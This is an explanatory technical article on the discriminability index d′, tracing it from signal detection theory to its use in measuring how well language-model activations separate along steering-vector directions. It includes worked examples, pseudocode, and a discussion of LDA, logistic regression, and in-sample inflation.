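# The discriminability index d′ as a measure of separation between activation distributions in language models

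## Where d′ comes from and what it is applied to in language models

The discriminability index d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the means of two distributions, in units of their standard deviation. It comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer decides whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain. Radar researchers did much of the early work, and by the mid-1950s psychologists were applying the theory to human vision. Since 2025 interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have computed d′ on numbers recorded inside language models. They want to know whether a model's internal state differs clearly between text that shows some behaviour and text that does not. A clear difference may indicate that they can change the behaviour by altering that state.

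### The detection problem

Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of lecture notes from New York University, introduces the theory with a radiologist who examines a CT scan for a tumour. The scan produces an internal response in the radiologist, roughly an impression of how suspicious the image looks. This response varies between scans, and even between glances at the same scan. Over many scans of healthy lungs, the responses form a bell curve called the noise distribution. Over many scans with a tumour, they form a second bell curve, the signal distribution, which is shifted towards more suspicious impressions. The curves overlap, so a healthy lung sometimes looks more suspicious than a diseased one.

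The radiologist needs a threshold, which psychologists also call the criterion, and answers "yes" above it and "no" below it. A "yes" when there is a tumour is a hit, and a "yes" when there is none is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of the signal distribution above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the noise distribution above it. Lowering the threshold catches more tumours but also sends more healthy people for a biopsy. As long as the curves overlap, no threshold catches every tumour without false alarms.

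How hard the task is depends on the curves and not on the threshold. If both curves have the standard deviation σ, and their means are μ₀ for noise and μ₁ for signal, then

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

When d′ is 0, the two means coincide and the observer cannot tell signal from noise. The value rises when the means move apart or the curves become narrower. For example, means that lie 4 units apart give a d′ of 1 if the standard deviation is 4, and a d′ of 4 if it is 1.

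### Why the threshold drops out

A psychologist cannot observe the radiologist's internal response, and so cannot measure μ₀, μ₁ or σ. But the psychologist can count hits and false alarms, and under the right assumptions the hit rate and false-alarm rate are enough to calculate d′.

Call the threshold c. In a normal distribution, the share of cases above c depends only on how many standard deviations c lies below the mean. The function z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a share back into that number of standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Therefore

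z(hit rate) = (μ₁ − c) / σ

z(false-alarm rate) = (μ₀ − c) / σ

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c:

z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ = d′

An observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. The threshold lies one standard deviation below the signal mean and one above the noise mean, so the means are two standard deviations apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, use the same pair of curves with a more lenient threshold and get 93.32% hits and 30.85% false alarms. The z values of these rates are 1.5 and −0.5, so their difference, d′, is again 2. The table adds a strict threshold at the signal mean. Its last column assumes that half of all trials contain a signal.

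| Threshold (noise mean 0, signal mean 2, σ = 1) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hits) − z(false alarms) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 | 81% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 84% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 0 − (−2) = 2 | 74% |

The share of correct answers varies by ten percentage points across the three rows, although the observer's evidence is the same in each. An exercise in the online statistics tutorial WISE gives a similar example with less skilled observers: one has 85% hits and 52% false alarms, another 77% and 40%, and a third 30% and 6.5%, yet all have a d′ of about 1. The hit rates alone would make the first observer seem far better than the third.

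Psychologists say that d′ measures sensitivity, and they call the general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" response bias. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the separation of the two as signal detection theory's major contribution to psychology. In one of their examples, Garland told the Radiological Society of North America in 1949 that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This disturbed the profession until people realized that the radiologists were, in part, applying different thresholds. More training in reading X-rays would not have removed that part of the disagreement.

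The threshold cancels exactly only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal standard deviations particularly doubtful.

Neuroscientists also compute discriminability indices from the firing of single neurons. In *Modulation of metastable ensemble dynamics explains optimal coding at moderate arousal*, Papadopoulos, Jo and colleagues (2024) played tones of five frequencies to awake mice and recorded from the auditory cortex, which processes sound. The mice had no task, so there were no hits or false alarms to count. The researchers instead computed an index for each cell from the recordings, and found that it was highest, on average, when the animal's pupils were moderately dilated, a sign of medium arousal. Work on language models is more like this experiment than the radiologist's, because it also uses recorded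 internal values.

### Activations and contrastive pairs

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduced d′ to the study of steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), explains the method at greater length.

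A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them using information from the surrounding tokens. Researchers call the sequence of vectors from layer to layer the residual stream. Here, an activation is the vector in the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the Meta model that Braun used, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

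To find out how a behaviour appears in a model's activations, researchers compare inputs that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. One of Braun's examples is myopic reward, the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. The prompt offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and lists the patient choice as (A) and the impatient choice as (B). Braun turns this prompt into a contrastive pair of inputs, one ending with the answer "B", which shows the behaviour, and the other ending with "A", which does not. Braun runs each input through the model separately and records the layer 13 activation at the position of the answer letter. The input ending in "B" yields a positive activation, and the input ending in "A" yields a negative one.

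A single pair is poor evidence about myopia because its two activations also follow different letters, one A and the other B. Averaging over many pairs removes this difference only if the impatient choice is labelled A about as often as B. Even that may not be enough, because Tan and colleagues, whose 2024 study of steering vectors Braun builds on, found that models are biased toward certain answer tokens despite balanced training data.

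### The steering vector

Braun uses 250 contrastive pairs for each behaviour, subtracts the negative activation from the positive one in every pair, and averages the differences. The result is the steering vector s. Since the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means,

s = mean of (a⁺ − a⁻) = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the two activations of a pair, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean positive and the mean negative activation. Panickssery and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 as contrastive activation addition. An earlier technique took the difference from a single pair of texts.

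To steer the model, the researcher gives it a new money question with no answer filled in and adds s, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at layer 13 while the model computes its answer. If steering works, the model's preference shifts towards the impatient choice. Steering works well for some behaviours and hardly at all for others, and on some individual questions it shifts the preference the wrong way. Braun and colleagues proposed d′ as one indicator to help predict which of these outcomes to expect.

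### Projection onto a line

d′ needs two distributions of single numbers, whereas an activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Projection reduces each point to one number. The researcher chooses a direction, draws a line along it, and notes where on the line each activation falls when one drops a perpendicular from it. Arithmetically this is a dot product: for a direction u of length 1, the projection of the activation a is a · u.

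Suppose, in two dimensions, that the mean negative activation is (1, 2) and the mean positive activation is (5, 2). The steering vector is then (4, 0), and the unit vector u is (1, 0). Activations at (4, 7) and (4, −30) both have a projection of 4, because the second coordinate has no effect on the result. In the real model, projection discards 4,095 dimensions in the same way.

The difference-of-means line passes through the two means and runs in the direction of the steering vector. Braun and colleagues measure positions on it with a coordinate κ (kappa), scaled so that the negative mean is at −1, the midpoint between the means at 0, and the positive mean at +1. In the example, the midpoint is at 3 and each mean is 2 units from it, so the activation at (4, 7) has a κ of 0.5, halfway from the midpoint to the positive mean.

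After projection, the researcher has 250 numbers from inputs with the impatient answer and 250 from inputs with the patient one. Their distributions correspond to the two curves of the detection problem, with the patient inputs as the noise trials, the impatient inputs as the signal trials, and κ as the internal response. d′ is the distance between the two means divided by a kind of average of the two standard deviations, which replaces the single σ. The length of the steering vector alone would be a poor substitute because it gives the distance but leaves out the spread. Even when the means are far apart, the activations can scatter so widely along the line that the positive and negative ones are thoroughly mixed.

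*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a later paper on more efficient ways to set up steering, credits Braun with proposing to compute d′ on this line. It notes that d′ can be computed from the same activations as the steering vector, so measuring it requires no further runs of the model.

### Inferring d′ and computing it

Psychologists estimate d′ from an observer's answers and have to assume that the two underlying distributions are normal with equal standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that testing this assumption requires graded ratings, because yes/no answers are not enough. An interpretability researcher has every value of κ, and so can calculate the means and standard deviations directly, without a threshold, and plot the two distributions to inspect their shape.

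The two routes differ most visibly when the distributions do not overlap. An observer with 100% hits and no false alarms has an infinite d′, since z(100%) is infinite. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual remedy is to count half a miss and half a false alarm where there were none. With 250 trials of each kind, this gives a d′ of about 5.8, however far apart the distributions are. Direct calculation has no such ceiling. If the positive and negative values of κ each have a standard deviation of 0.2, their means are ten standard deviations apart, so d′ is 10.

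The spread also has a different origin in language models than in people. A person's internal response varies partly because the stimuli vary and partly because the nervous system is noisy. A language model that processes the same input twice produces the same activations, apart from rounding, so the spread along the line comes almost entirely from differences between questions. d′ therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model. For the same model, a hundred nearly identical questions about 10 dollars and 100 dollars would tend to give narrower distributions, and a higher d′, than a hundred questions about money, food and holidays.

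A more serious difference is that the radiologist's answer depends on the internal response, so d′ can describe the radiologist's ability. In the myopia example, the researcher supplied the answer letter, so the model did not choose an answer. The researcher also chose the line. A high d′ shows that the activations for the two kinds of input are well separated along that line, but the later layers may not use that direction when the model picks an answer. Researchers can settle this causal question by adding the steering vector and seeing if the answers change.

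## Computing d′ from recorded activations

Computing d′ takes a few lines of code. The choice of inputs and of where in the model to record activations can change the result far more than any detail of the arithmetic.

### Building the pairs

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to keep paired inputs almost identical. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), the preprint that introduced that method, uses paired prompts that differ by a single token. Researchers still have to balance the answer letters, so that the answer showing the behaviour is equally likely to be A or B, as in the datasets of *Sweep Less, Steer More*. Otherwise d′ could be high because the activations differ by letter, even if the model barely represents the behaviour.

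Free-text answers are harder to pair. *Sweep Less, Steer More* first used the model's ordinary answer as the negative example and had another model edit it into a positive one. This worked badly because the ordinary answer often didn't commit to either option. For example, when offered one chocolate cake today or two in two days, the model said that people often choose the cake today, but it didn't choose the two cakes itself. The paper then had the model write both answers under opposite system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation. One was to always prefer immediate rewards, and the other was to always prefer long-term benefits.

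A model does not always follow such instructions. *Persona Matters* (2026), which builds steering vectors for traits relevant to education, keeps a response only if a second model scores it at least 50 out of 100 on both showing the trait and coherence. Without such a filter, some responses end up in the wrong set, which usually lowers d′ by pulling the two means together and widening the spread.

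The line also depends on the number of pairs, because the researcher has to estimate two means from them. Braun drew random subsets from 500 pairs for each of 36 behaviours and compared their steering vectors with the vector from all 500. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For most behaviours, 100 pairs gave a similarity above 0.9, and 150 pairs gave one above 0.95. These figures are slightly too high because each subset was part of the 500. Even if the direction is stable, measuring d′ on the same pairs used to set the direction inflates d′.

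### Where to record

Braun records the vector that layer 13 passes to layer 14, after layer 13's attention and feed-forward network have added their updates. A single run of the model produces such a vector at every layer, so a researcher can save them all and compute a separate d′ for each layer.

The token position needs more thought. Researchers commonly use one of four options:

| Token position | How the two inputs differ | What the activation reflects |
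|---|---|---|
| Answer token | In the answer letter at the end | The chosen answer, in the context of the question |
| Last prompt token | In instructions or examples before the question | The model's state just before it starts to answer |
| Last response token | In the whole free-text response | The response as a whole, from its final position |
| Mean over response tokens | In the whole free-text response | The average state during the response |

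The answer token is the letter itself. Braun's inputs stop at "(B", without the closing bracket, so the letter is also the last token. If the input ended in "(B)", code that always takes the last token could record the activations at the bracket instead.

The last prompt token comes before the answer, so the two inputs would be identical unless the researcher added something. Braun and colleagues put instructions or five worked examples that either encourage or discourage the behaviour before the question. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) compared activations at the last input token with and without an instruction and found that the model encodes information about the instruction there, which offers some support for recording activations at this token.

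A high d′ at the last prompt token is difficult to interpret. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, all positive inputs for a behaviour share one system prompt and all negative inputs share another, so the two sets differ consistently in the wording of an instruction as well as in the behaviour. That may be why the highest d′ was 29.3 at this position, but only 6.9 for the mean over response tokens and 4.0 for the last response token, both recorded without the system prompt.

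*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains the trade-off between using the last response token and using the mean. The last token's activation can summarize the text because that token has received information from all the tokens before it. The mean gives every token equal weight, which dilutes a signal that appears in only a few of them. For example, one impatient response in *Sweep Less, Steer More* opens with a demand for a dollar and ends with a suggestion to celebrate with a candy bar. The words that express the preference are far from the last token, but the mean includes them along with all the other words.

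No token position is best for every purpose. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while max pooling, which keeps the largest value over all tokens, worked best for social and governance content. The choice of token also affects steering. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports a very large performance gap between token choices across 512 concepts.

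The direction and the projections should come from the same token position. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took a direction from last-token activations and used it to score every token that carried the concept. The highest of these scores separated the two classes less well than the last token's score alone, and the researchers concluded that the direction does not transfer to scoring every token. Braun found that steering vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 when they came from different types of prompt. One reason may be that predicting an answer letter requires different computations from predicting the bracket after it. The same d′ at two positions can therefore describe separation along almost unrelated directions.

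### From two sets of activations to one number

Once both sets are complete, the researcher computes the steering vector s = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and projects every activation onto its direction. If P⁺ stands for the projected positive activations and P⁻ for the projected negative ones, then

d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½(var P⁺ + var P⁻))

The denominator is the square root of the average of the two variances. If both standard deviations equal σ, the denominator is σ, and the formula is the one from signal detection theory. If they are 1 and 3, the average variance is 5 and the denominator is about 2.24, slightly more than their average of 2. The formula also works for projections onto other directions, such as one found by a trained classifier.

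A two-dimensional example with three activations of each kind shows every step. The positive activations are (3, 1), (4, 0) and (5, 2). The negative ones are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0).

1. The mean positive activation is (4, 1), and the mean negative activation is (1, 1).
2. Their difference, the steering vector s, is (3, 0). The unit vector in this direction is (1, 0).
3. Projection onto the unit vector keeps only the first coordinate. P⁺ is 3, 4, 5 and P⁻ is 0, 1, 2.
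4. The projected means are 4 and 1, so the numerator is 3.
5. In both sets, the values deviate from their mean by −1, 0 and 1, and the squared deviations add up to 2. Sample variance divides this sum by one less than the number of values, which gives 2/2 = 1.
6. d′ = 3 / √(½(1 + 1)) = 3.

Population variance divides by the full number of values, so each variance is 2/3 instead of 1. The denominator falls to about 0.816, and d′ rises to 3.67. Braun's formula contains only "var", which could mean population or sample variance. Software defaults also differ, since NumPy's variance function computes population variance and PyTorch's computes sample variance.

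With n activations in each set, using the population variance (dividing by n) instead of the sample variance (dividing by n − 1) makes d′ larger by a factor of √(n/(n − 1)). The increase is 22% for three activations, 5% for ten and 0.2% for 250. The choice is unimportant in experiments of Braun's size, but a researcher with ten pairs should state which variance they used.

The second coordinates in the example have no effect on d′, although they vary as much as the first. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) uses a related signal-to-noise ratio that does include them. It is the squared distance between the means divided by the total variance of both sets over all dimensions. In the example this gives 9/4 = 2.25. Counting only the variance along the line would give 9/2 = 4.5, which is half of d′ squared. In a real model, the thousands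 of dimensions that d′ ignores can make up most of the denominator.

### The κ coordinate

The projection can also use κ, the coordinate that puts the two means at −1 and +1. Braun computes it for an activation a as

κ = 2 · (a − μ) · s / ‖s‖²

where μ is the midpoint between the two means and ‖s‖ is the length of the steering vector. Without the factor of 2, the formula measures how far a lies from the midpoint in lengths of the steering vector. Each mean is half a length from the midpoint, so doubling the result puts them at −1 and +1.

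This fixes the numerator of d′. Since μ⁺ − μ equals s/2, the κ of the positive mean is 2 · (s/2) · s / ‖s‖² = 1, and in the same way the κ of the negative mean is −1. The distance between them is always 2, so

d′ = 2 / √(½(var κ⁺ + var κ⁻))

where κ⁺ and κ⁻ are the κ values of the positive and the negative activations. In the worked example, the midpoint is (2.5, 1) and ‖s‖² is 9. For an activation whose first coordinate is x, κ is therefore ⅔(x − 2.5).

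| Activation | Set | Projection | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | positive | 3 | 1/3 |
| (4, 0) | positive | 4 | 1 |
| (5, 2) | positive | 5 | 5/3 |
| (0, 1) | negative | 0 | −5/3 |
| (1, 2) | negative | 1 | −1 |
| (2, 0) | negative | 2 | −1/3 |

The κ values in each set have a sample standard deviation of 2/3, so the difference of 2 between the means again gives a d′ of 3. With the population standard deviation, 0.544, d′ is again 3.67.

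κ makes plots easy to compare because the means are in the same two places for every behaviour and layer, so only the width of the distributions varies. An illustration in *Sweep Less, Steer More* has a pooled spread of about 0.65, which gives a d′ of about 3.1. A spread of 0.5 would give a d′ of 4, and a spread of 2 would give a d′ of 1.

The numerator is exactly 2 only when the researcher projects the same activations used to calculate the means. New activations of the same kind might have means at −0.9 and 0.8, for example, which would make the numerator 1.7. Code that will process new data should calculate the numerator rather than assume it is 2.

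### Why the size of the activations does not matter

The example gave the same d′ for ordinary projections and for κ because d′ does not depend on the zero point or the unit of measurement. Adding a constant to every projection moves both means equally and does not change the variances. Multiplying every projection by a constant multiplies the standard deviations and the distance between the means by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. A researcher can therefore take the dot product with s itself instead of with the unit vector. The projections in the example are then 9, 12, 15 and 0, 3, 6. The means are 9 apart and the standard deviation is 3, so d′ is still 3.

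This property is useful because activations tend to grow from layer to layer. According to *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), their length increases by a factor of 4.3 across the analysed layers of GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. If all six activations in the example were 4.4 times as long, the steering vector would grow from 3 to 13.2, but d′ would remain 3. Ranking layers by the length of the steering vector would tend to favour late layers merely because all activations are larger there. d′ rises from one layer to the next only if the distance between the means grows faster than the spread.

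The factor cancels only if it is the same for all activations. Some researchers instead scale each activation to length 1, which can change d′. In the example, this would move both the positive activation (4, 0) and the negative activation (2, 0) to (1, 0), and d′ would drop from 3 to about 1.2. Stretching some coordinates more than others can also change d′, because it alters the direction of the steering vector and the spread along it.

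Scale invariance makes layers comparable only when the inputs and the token position stay the same.

### The sign and the pairs

The absolute value in the numerator makes d′ positive whichever mean is higher. It changes nothing when the researcher projects the same activations that defined the line, since the positive mean is always further along s than the negative mean. The sign is informative when the line comes from elsewhere, such as another dataset, because the positive mean may then be the lower one.

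It is safer to compute the signed difference and report the sign, because the absolute value hides reversals. Suppose a researcher applies the line from the worked example to a second dataset, in which the positive activations project to 0, 1, 2 and the negative ones to 3, 4, 5. The formula still gives 3, even though adding the original steering vector would now move activations away from the second dataset's positive examples. Without the absolute value, the result is −3.

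d′ also does not depend on which positive activation is paired with which negative one. In the example, pairing the projections as 3 with 0, 4 with 1 and 5 with 2 gives a difference of 3 in every pair. Pairing 3 with 2, 4 with 1 and 5 with 0 gives differences of 1, 3 and 5. Although the differences are less consistent in the second pairing, d′ is the same because the means and variances of the two sets have not changed.

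### Pseudocode

The following function takes two tables of activations from one layer and one token position, with one row per input. It uses sample variance and keeps the sign of d′. The symbol @ stands for the dot product.

```
function d_prime(pos, neg):
    mean_pos = average of the rows of pos
    mean_neg = average of the rows of neg
    s        = mean_pos - mean_neg
    mid      = (mean_pos + mean_neg) / 2

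    k_pos = 2 * ((pos - mid) @ s) / (s @ s)    # one κ per positive input
    k_neg = 2 * ((neg - mid) @ s) / (s @ s)    # one κ per negative input

    spread = sqrt((sample_var(k_pos) + sample_var(k_neg)) / 2)
    return (mean(k_pos) - mean(k_neg)) / spread
```

Two checks catch most mistakes. The mean of `k_pos` should be 1 and the mean of `k_neg` should be −1, apart from rounding. For the six activations in the worked example, the function should return 3, and a result of 3.67 means the variance function divides by n instead of n − 1. To apply a line to new data, the researcher keeps `s` and `mid` from the original activations and recomputes only the κ values, their means and the spread.

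## Choosing the direction and avoiding inflated estimates

The same two sets of activations can have a d′ of 1 along one direction and 4 along another, so a d′ value means little unless the researcher specifies the direction. A direction fitted to a set of activations will have a higher d′ on those activations than on new ones, and the difference can be large when the activations have thousands of dimensions.

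### The difference of means and the best direction

Suppose the positive and negative activations have the same covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. Let δ be the difference between the two true means, which the steering vector estimates. Along a direction w, the projected means lie |wᵀδ| apart and the projections have the variance wᵀΣw, so

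d′(w) = |wᵀδ| / √(wᵀΣw)

On the difference-of-means line, w is δ itself, and the formula becomes

d′ = ‖δ‖² / √(δᵀΣδ)

To find the direction with the highest d′, write wᵀδ as the dot product of Σ^½w and Σ^(−½)δ. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths. The length of Σ^½w is √(wᵀΣw), the denominator of d′, so it cancels and leaves the length of Σ^(−½)δ:

highest d′ = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

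d′ reaches this value when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for the greatest spread between classes relative to the spread within them, chooses exactly this direction. Statisticians call the value itself the Mahalanobis distance between the means.

For example, let δ be (2, 2), and let the two coordinates be uncorrelated with variances of 16 and 0.25 (standard deviations of 4 and 0.5). The difference of means weights the coordinates equally and gives a d′ of 8/√65 = 0.99. LDA weights them 0.125 and 8, so the noisier first coordinate has little effect, and d′ is √(0.25 + 16) = 4.03. The last column of the table assumes normal distributions and a threshold halfway between the means.

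| Direction | w | d′ | Activations on the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate alone | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 60% |
| Difference of means | (2, 2) | 0.99 | 69% |
| Second coordinate alone | (0, 1) | 4.00 | 98% |
| LDA | (0.125, 8) | 4.03 | 98% |

If every dimension had the same variance and none were correlated, LDA would choose the difference of means.

Correlation between coordinates can make the difference-of-means and LDA directions differ even more. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (Das and Geisler, 2020) gives a formula for the highest d′ possible with two correlated coordinates. Suppose the means differ by one standard deviation in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, and the coordinates have a correlation of 0.9. The difference of means uses only the first coordinate, so its d′ is 1. The formula gives a maximum of 2.29.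 LDA reaches it by subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first, which removes much of their shared noise. LDA therefore gives a large weight to a coordinate whose mean is the same with and without the behaviour.

Das and Geisler also point out that a slice through the two means is easily confused with a projection onto the line through them. The slice includes only points lying exactly on that line, and its d′ equals the Mahalanobis distance. The projection moves every point onto the line, including points far to the side. In the example with variances of 16 and 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.70 for the slice and 2.85 for the projection. The means are 2.83 apart, so d′ is 4.03 for the slice and 0.99 for the projection. Interpretability researchers use the projection when they compute d′ on the difference-of-means line.

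### What each direction can tell a researcher

Steering moves activations along the difference-of-means line. Adding the difference-of-means vector once moves the negative mean to the positive mean, a distance of d′ standard deviations, so d′ measures the size of this step relative to the spread the activations already have along the line. At a d′ of 0.99, the step is about as large as the ordinary variation between questions.

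The highest d′ over all directions measures how well the best linear readout could tell the two sets apart. A linear readout compares a weighted sum of the activation's values with a threshold.

A low d′ on the difference-of-means line does not prove that steering will fail. In the two-dimensional example, adding the steering vector also moves activations by 4.03 standard deviations along the LDA direction, so steering could work well if later layers used that direction to determine the behaviour. Braun plots the negative activations along the LDA direction after adding the steering vector, and they overlap the positive ones. The plot cannot show whether the model uses the LDA direction, because μ⁻ + s = μ⁺ makes the two means coincide along every direction.

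A good readout also does not guarantee that steering works. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of 25 language models to recognise grammatical forms such as plural and past tense. In the middle layers of some models, activations varied along very few directions, and steering was less effective there even though the classifiers remained accurate. Li and Subramani judged steering by a classifier's prediction, so this result concerns changes inside the model, not changes in its text.

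Sometimes even the best direction separates the groups poorly. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. They then grouped the input vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 by last digit. The group means were further apart in the LSTM, but a linear classifier identified the last digit well in the transformer and only at chance level in the LSTM. The researchers traced this to the spread within the groups, which was largest in the same directions as the differences between the means. They measured separability with the ratio that LDA maximises, which was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM. For two groups of equal size, this ratio is a quarter of the square of the highest d′.

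Logistic regression is another common way to fit a direction. It learns weights that turn an activation into a probability that the activation belongs to the positive class. LDA needs only the means and the covariance matrix, whereas logistic regression fits its weights to the individual activations. Activations near the boundary influence the weights most.

To predict the effect of a steering vector, a researcher should compute d′ along that vector. A fitted direction is better for testing whether the model represents a behaviour linearly at all. A high d′ along the fitted direction and a low one along a difference-of-means steering vector may mean that the behaviour is present but the steering vector points partly into noise. This comparison is only fair on activations not used for fitting.

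### Braun's comparison of three directions

Braun computed d′ for 36 behaviours along the difference of means, the LDA direction and the logistic-regression direction. For each behaviour, he fitted the LDA and logistic-regression directions to 500 positive and 500 negative activations and projected the same 1,000 activations onto them. He used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similarly two methods ranked the behaviours by d′.

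| Directions compared | Correlation of d′ across 36 behaviours |
|---|---|
| Difference of means and logistic regression | significant |
| LDA and logistic regression | significant |
| Difference of means and LDA | not significant |

Braun concludes that separation between positive and negative activations predicts how reliably steering works, whichever of these directions one uses to measure it. The evidence is strongest for the difference-of-means line, where he correlated d′ directly with steering results. For the other two directions, the table compares d′ values only with each other. Even if d′ on the difference-of-means line has a rank correlation with both steering success and d′ on another line, d′ on that other line may be unrelated to steering success. To support his conclusion for all three directions, Braun would have had to correlate each d′ with the steering results.

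His plots give some idea of what such a test might find. They show the behaviours in four groups of nine, ordered from most to least steerable. For logistic regression, he writes in the captions that d′ is slightly lower on average in the second group and falls further as steerability decreases. For LDA, he describes the second group as about as separable as the first and writes that separability "does not significantly change" in the third, so any relation with steerability would have to come mostly from the last group.

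Braun's thesis is inconsistent about the LDA direction. In the main text, he writes that the distributions of less steerable behaviours do not overlap on it, but in his caption for the nine least steerable behaviours he describes them as overlapping. One of the two may be a slip. He also writes in the discussion that separability on the LDA direction correlates with separability on the difference-of-means line, but this was the only correlation in the table that was not significant.

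LDA separability may still help predict steering. With only 36 behaviours, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.33 to be significant at the 5% level, so Braun could easily have missed a weak relation. But his results don't fully support the claim that any of the three directions can be used. They support it for the difference of means, make it plausible for logistic regression and leave it open for LDA.

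### Perfect separation in high dimensions

A more basic problem is that a direction fitted to fewer activations than they have dimensions can separate those activations perfectly. Braun fitted his directions to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each. Finding a direction on which every positive activation projects to exactly +1 and every negative one to exactly −1 means solving 1,000 linear equations with 4,096 unknown weights. A solution always exists unless some activation is an exact linear combination of others. Along that direction, the spread within each set is zero, so d′ is infinite.

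This also works with randomly assigned labels. Statisticians call the effect data piling, because the projected points pile up. The absence of overlap on the same activations used to fit the direction is therefore very weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour.

In practice, researchers get finite values of d′ because their software does not solve these equations exactly. LDA requires the inverse of the covariance matrix. With 500 activations in each set, the matrix has rank at most 998, so it has no inverse in 4,096 dimensions. The software works around this, for example by adding a constant λ to every variance. In the two-dimensional example, adding 1 lowers d′ on the resulting direction from 4.03 to 3.70, and adding 16 lowers it to 1.44. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means and d′ approaches 0.99.

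Logistic regression has a similar problem. When a direction separates the two sets perfectly, larger weights can always improve the fit, so the weights keep growing unless the software penalises their size or stops early. An in-sample d′ on either direction therefore depends partly on a software setting. Researchers should report that setting and keep it the same for every behaviour. Differences between behaviours can then still be informative, even though the absence of overlap is uninformative.

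Li and Subramani used random labels to check how much their classifiers had memorised. They gave each word form a random class, trained the same kind of classifier on these labels and subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. In English, linear classifiers identifying a word's base form (*walk* for *walked*) were 80–100% accurate in early layers, but the difference was close to zero. For grammatical form, accuracy was about 90–100% and the difference was 40–60 percentage points. Most of the success with base forms therefore may not reflect anything the model represents about them.

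Their test also shows a weakness of simply setting some data aside. The same words appear in many sentences, so a classifier that memorised a word during training can recognise it in a new sentence. Contrastive pairs that share a template pose the same risk. If a dataset contains 20 versions of the question about 10 dollars now or 100 dollars later, all 20 should go into the same part of the split.

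### Inflation on the difference-of-means line

The researcher computes the difference of means from the data, so measuring d′ along that direction on the same data is a form of circular analysis, even though the difference of means has no software setting and does not adjust to individual activations. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes this error, also called double dipping, as using the same data first to characterise the variables and then to draw statistical inferences from them.

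The size of the inflation follows from a short derivation. Assume that the behaviour makes no difference to the activations, so the true means are equal, and that the researcher has n independent examples in each set. The two sample means will still differ by chance. In each dimension, the variance of their difference is 2/n times the variance of the activations. Two averages follow:

average of ‖s‖² = 2 tr(Σ) / n

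average of sᵀΣs = 2 tr(Σ²) / n

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal, so tr(Σ) is the total variance over all dimensions. Along the steering vector, in-sample d′ is approximately ‖s‖² / √(sᵀΣs). Inserting the two averages gives

in-sample d′ with no true effect ≈ √(2 · PR / n), where PR = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

The participation ratio, PR, is an effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. It is 100 if they vary equally in 100 uncorrelated dimensions and not at all in the rest. In the earlier example, with variances of 16 and 0.25, it is 1.03 because almost all the variance is in one coordinate.

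With 250 examples per set and a PR of 100, in-sample d′ is about √0.8 = 0.89 even when the behaviour has no effect. The sample means differ by only about 0.09 standard deviations in each of the 100 dimensions. But the line runs through both sample means, so these small differences add up along it instead of cancelling.

The inflation is smaller when there is a true effect. If the activations vary equally in PR dimensions and the true difference-of-means line has a d′ of d, the estimated line gives a d′ of about √(d² + 2·PR/n) on the activations used to estimate it and about d² / √(d² + 2·PR/n) on new activations. The table uses a PR of 100.

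| True d′ | In-sample, n = 250 | New data, n = 250 | In-sample, n = 50 | New data, n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 0.75 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2.19 | 1.83 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 5.08 | 4.92 | 5.39 | 4.64 |

The d′ values for new data underestimate the separation along the true line because the estimated line points slightly in the wrong direction. They are correct for the estimated line, which a researcher would use for steering. With 50 examples, in-sample d′ barely distinguishes a behaviour with no effect from one with a true d′ of 1.

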